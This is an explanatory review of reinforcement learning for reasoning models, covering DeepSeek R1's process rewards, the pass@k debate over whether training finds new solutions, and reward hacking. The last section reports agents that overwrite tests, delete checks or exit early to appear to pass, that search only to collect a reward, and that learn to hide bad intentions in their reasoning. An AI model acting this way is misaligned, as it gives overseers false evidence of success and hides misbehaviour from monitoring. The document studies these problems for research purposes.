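DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried process rewards for its reasoning model R1 and gave them up. The company explained in its January 2025 report that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. It also found that a learned judge leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the judge to prevent this takes extra computing power and complicates training.

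Rewarding only changes in the judge's score would in theory help with the hacking, but it wouldn't make steps easier to define or judge. If the company kept retraining the judge, it would also need the formula for potentials that change during training.

### Does training find new solutions?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly increases how often a language model produces solutions it could already find. This challenged the natural interpretation of R1 and similar models, that reinforcement learning had taught them new ways to reason.

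Their evidence uses a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected pass@k for that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the original model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2%. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 11% to 45%, but its average pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

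Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more problems before training than after. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 steadily fell.

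A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one answer contained valid reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because code has to pass a set of tests.

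The trained model still solved fewer problems than the original at large k, even when the researchers added enough randomness to make its output as varied as the original's. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 helped slightly. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, produced a model that solved more problems than the original at every k. The small model could evidently learn solutions that it hadn't found through its own attempts.

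Some later results support Yue and colleagues, though not all of them are strong. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But these are fairly easy problems, and the paper also found a modest real gain in reasoning after 2,000 further training steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The test had 30 problems, so the drop is one problem.

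Chen and colleagues accept that coverage usually falls but dispute what this means. If a model has solved a problem once in eight attempts, it would almost certainly solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 and can only concentrate the model on fewer solutions. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the first five passes would have avoided most of the drop in coverage.

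They also tracked problems that the original model had failed 256 times in a row. Early in training, the model began to solve some of these, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. The newly solved problems are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Their experiment with all-wrong groups is more convincing because it raised pass@256 above the original model's on the same tests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities, by training it on a planned sequence of problems.

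*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. It attributes the loss to training on problems at the edge of the model's ability, which commits the model to one approach and makes it forget others that sometimes worked. The paper proposes a way to prevent this but doesn't claim its method finds new solutions.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so in principle it could already produce any solution. If training raises a solution's chance from one in a million to one in ten, the model has in practice discovered it, although strictly speaking, training has only made a solution that was already possible more frequent. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that standard training with small groups mostly reinforces solutions the model already finds fairly often,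 and that training aimed at unsolved problems can go further. The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results don't set a limit for much larger training runs.

### Exploiting the reward

An outcome reward is simple, but a model can still exploit it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes programming agents that overwrite the tests, delete checks or end the program early so that it appears to pass. Its own experiments use tasks in which a model must find the general rule behind a set of examples. The trained models learned to satisfy the answer checker without doing the intended reasoning. For instance, a checker that tests a rule only on the given examples can't distinguish a real rule from a list of those examples.

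Adding a reward for good working habits gives the model something else to exploit. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) studies research agents that are rewarded for both their results and how they reach them, and identifies a problem it calls "tool-call hacking". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a search because the procedure requires one, then guesses the answer from memory. The agent earns the reward for searching whether or not it uses what it found.

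Penalties can fail in a similar way. Yang and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model for signs of bad intentions in its written reasoning. Light pressure could improve behaviour, but strong pressure taught the model to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. This removed the evidence a designer would have used to spot the problem.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) connects this behaviour to exploration. Language models trained in small grid worlds built to test safety settled on strategies that earned reward before they had discovered the safe policy. The paper attributes this to the models' initial competence. An agent that starts by moving at random will sometimes find the safe policy by chance, but one that can already earn a fair reward has little reason to try other strategies.

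The paper also warns that better exploration alone may not solve the problem. Scoring a recorded safe run under the training reward would show whether the exploration or the reward is at fault.

In a June 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues conclude that reward shaping and reward hacking can't be treated separately, because each added term gives the model a new target to exploit. Designers now add terms for the length, format, style and readability of answers, as well as for progress. A model might, for example, learn to insert phrases that sound like careful reasoning without reasoning any more carefully. Yang and colleagues recommend developing each shaping term together with protection against its misuse.

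This is a sensible default, but a fixed potential-based term is much safer than a bonus for something like length or style, because it can't make a worse answer the best one. Leaving out every added term also doesn't make a reward safe, since models have learned to cheat pass-or-fail tests too. A designer who adds a term should therefore track the real success rate separately and read a sample of the answers, including those with the highest rewards.
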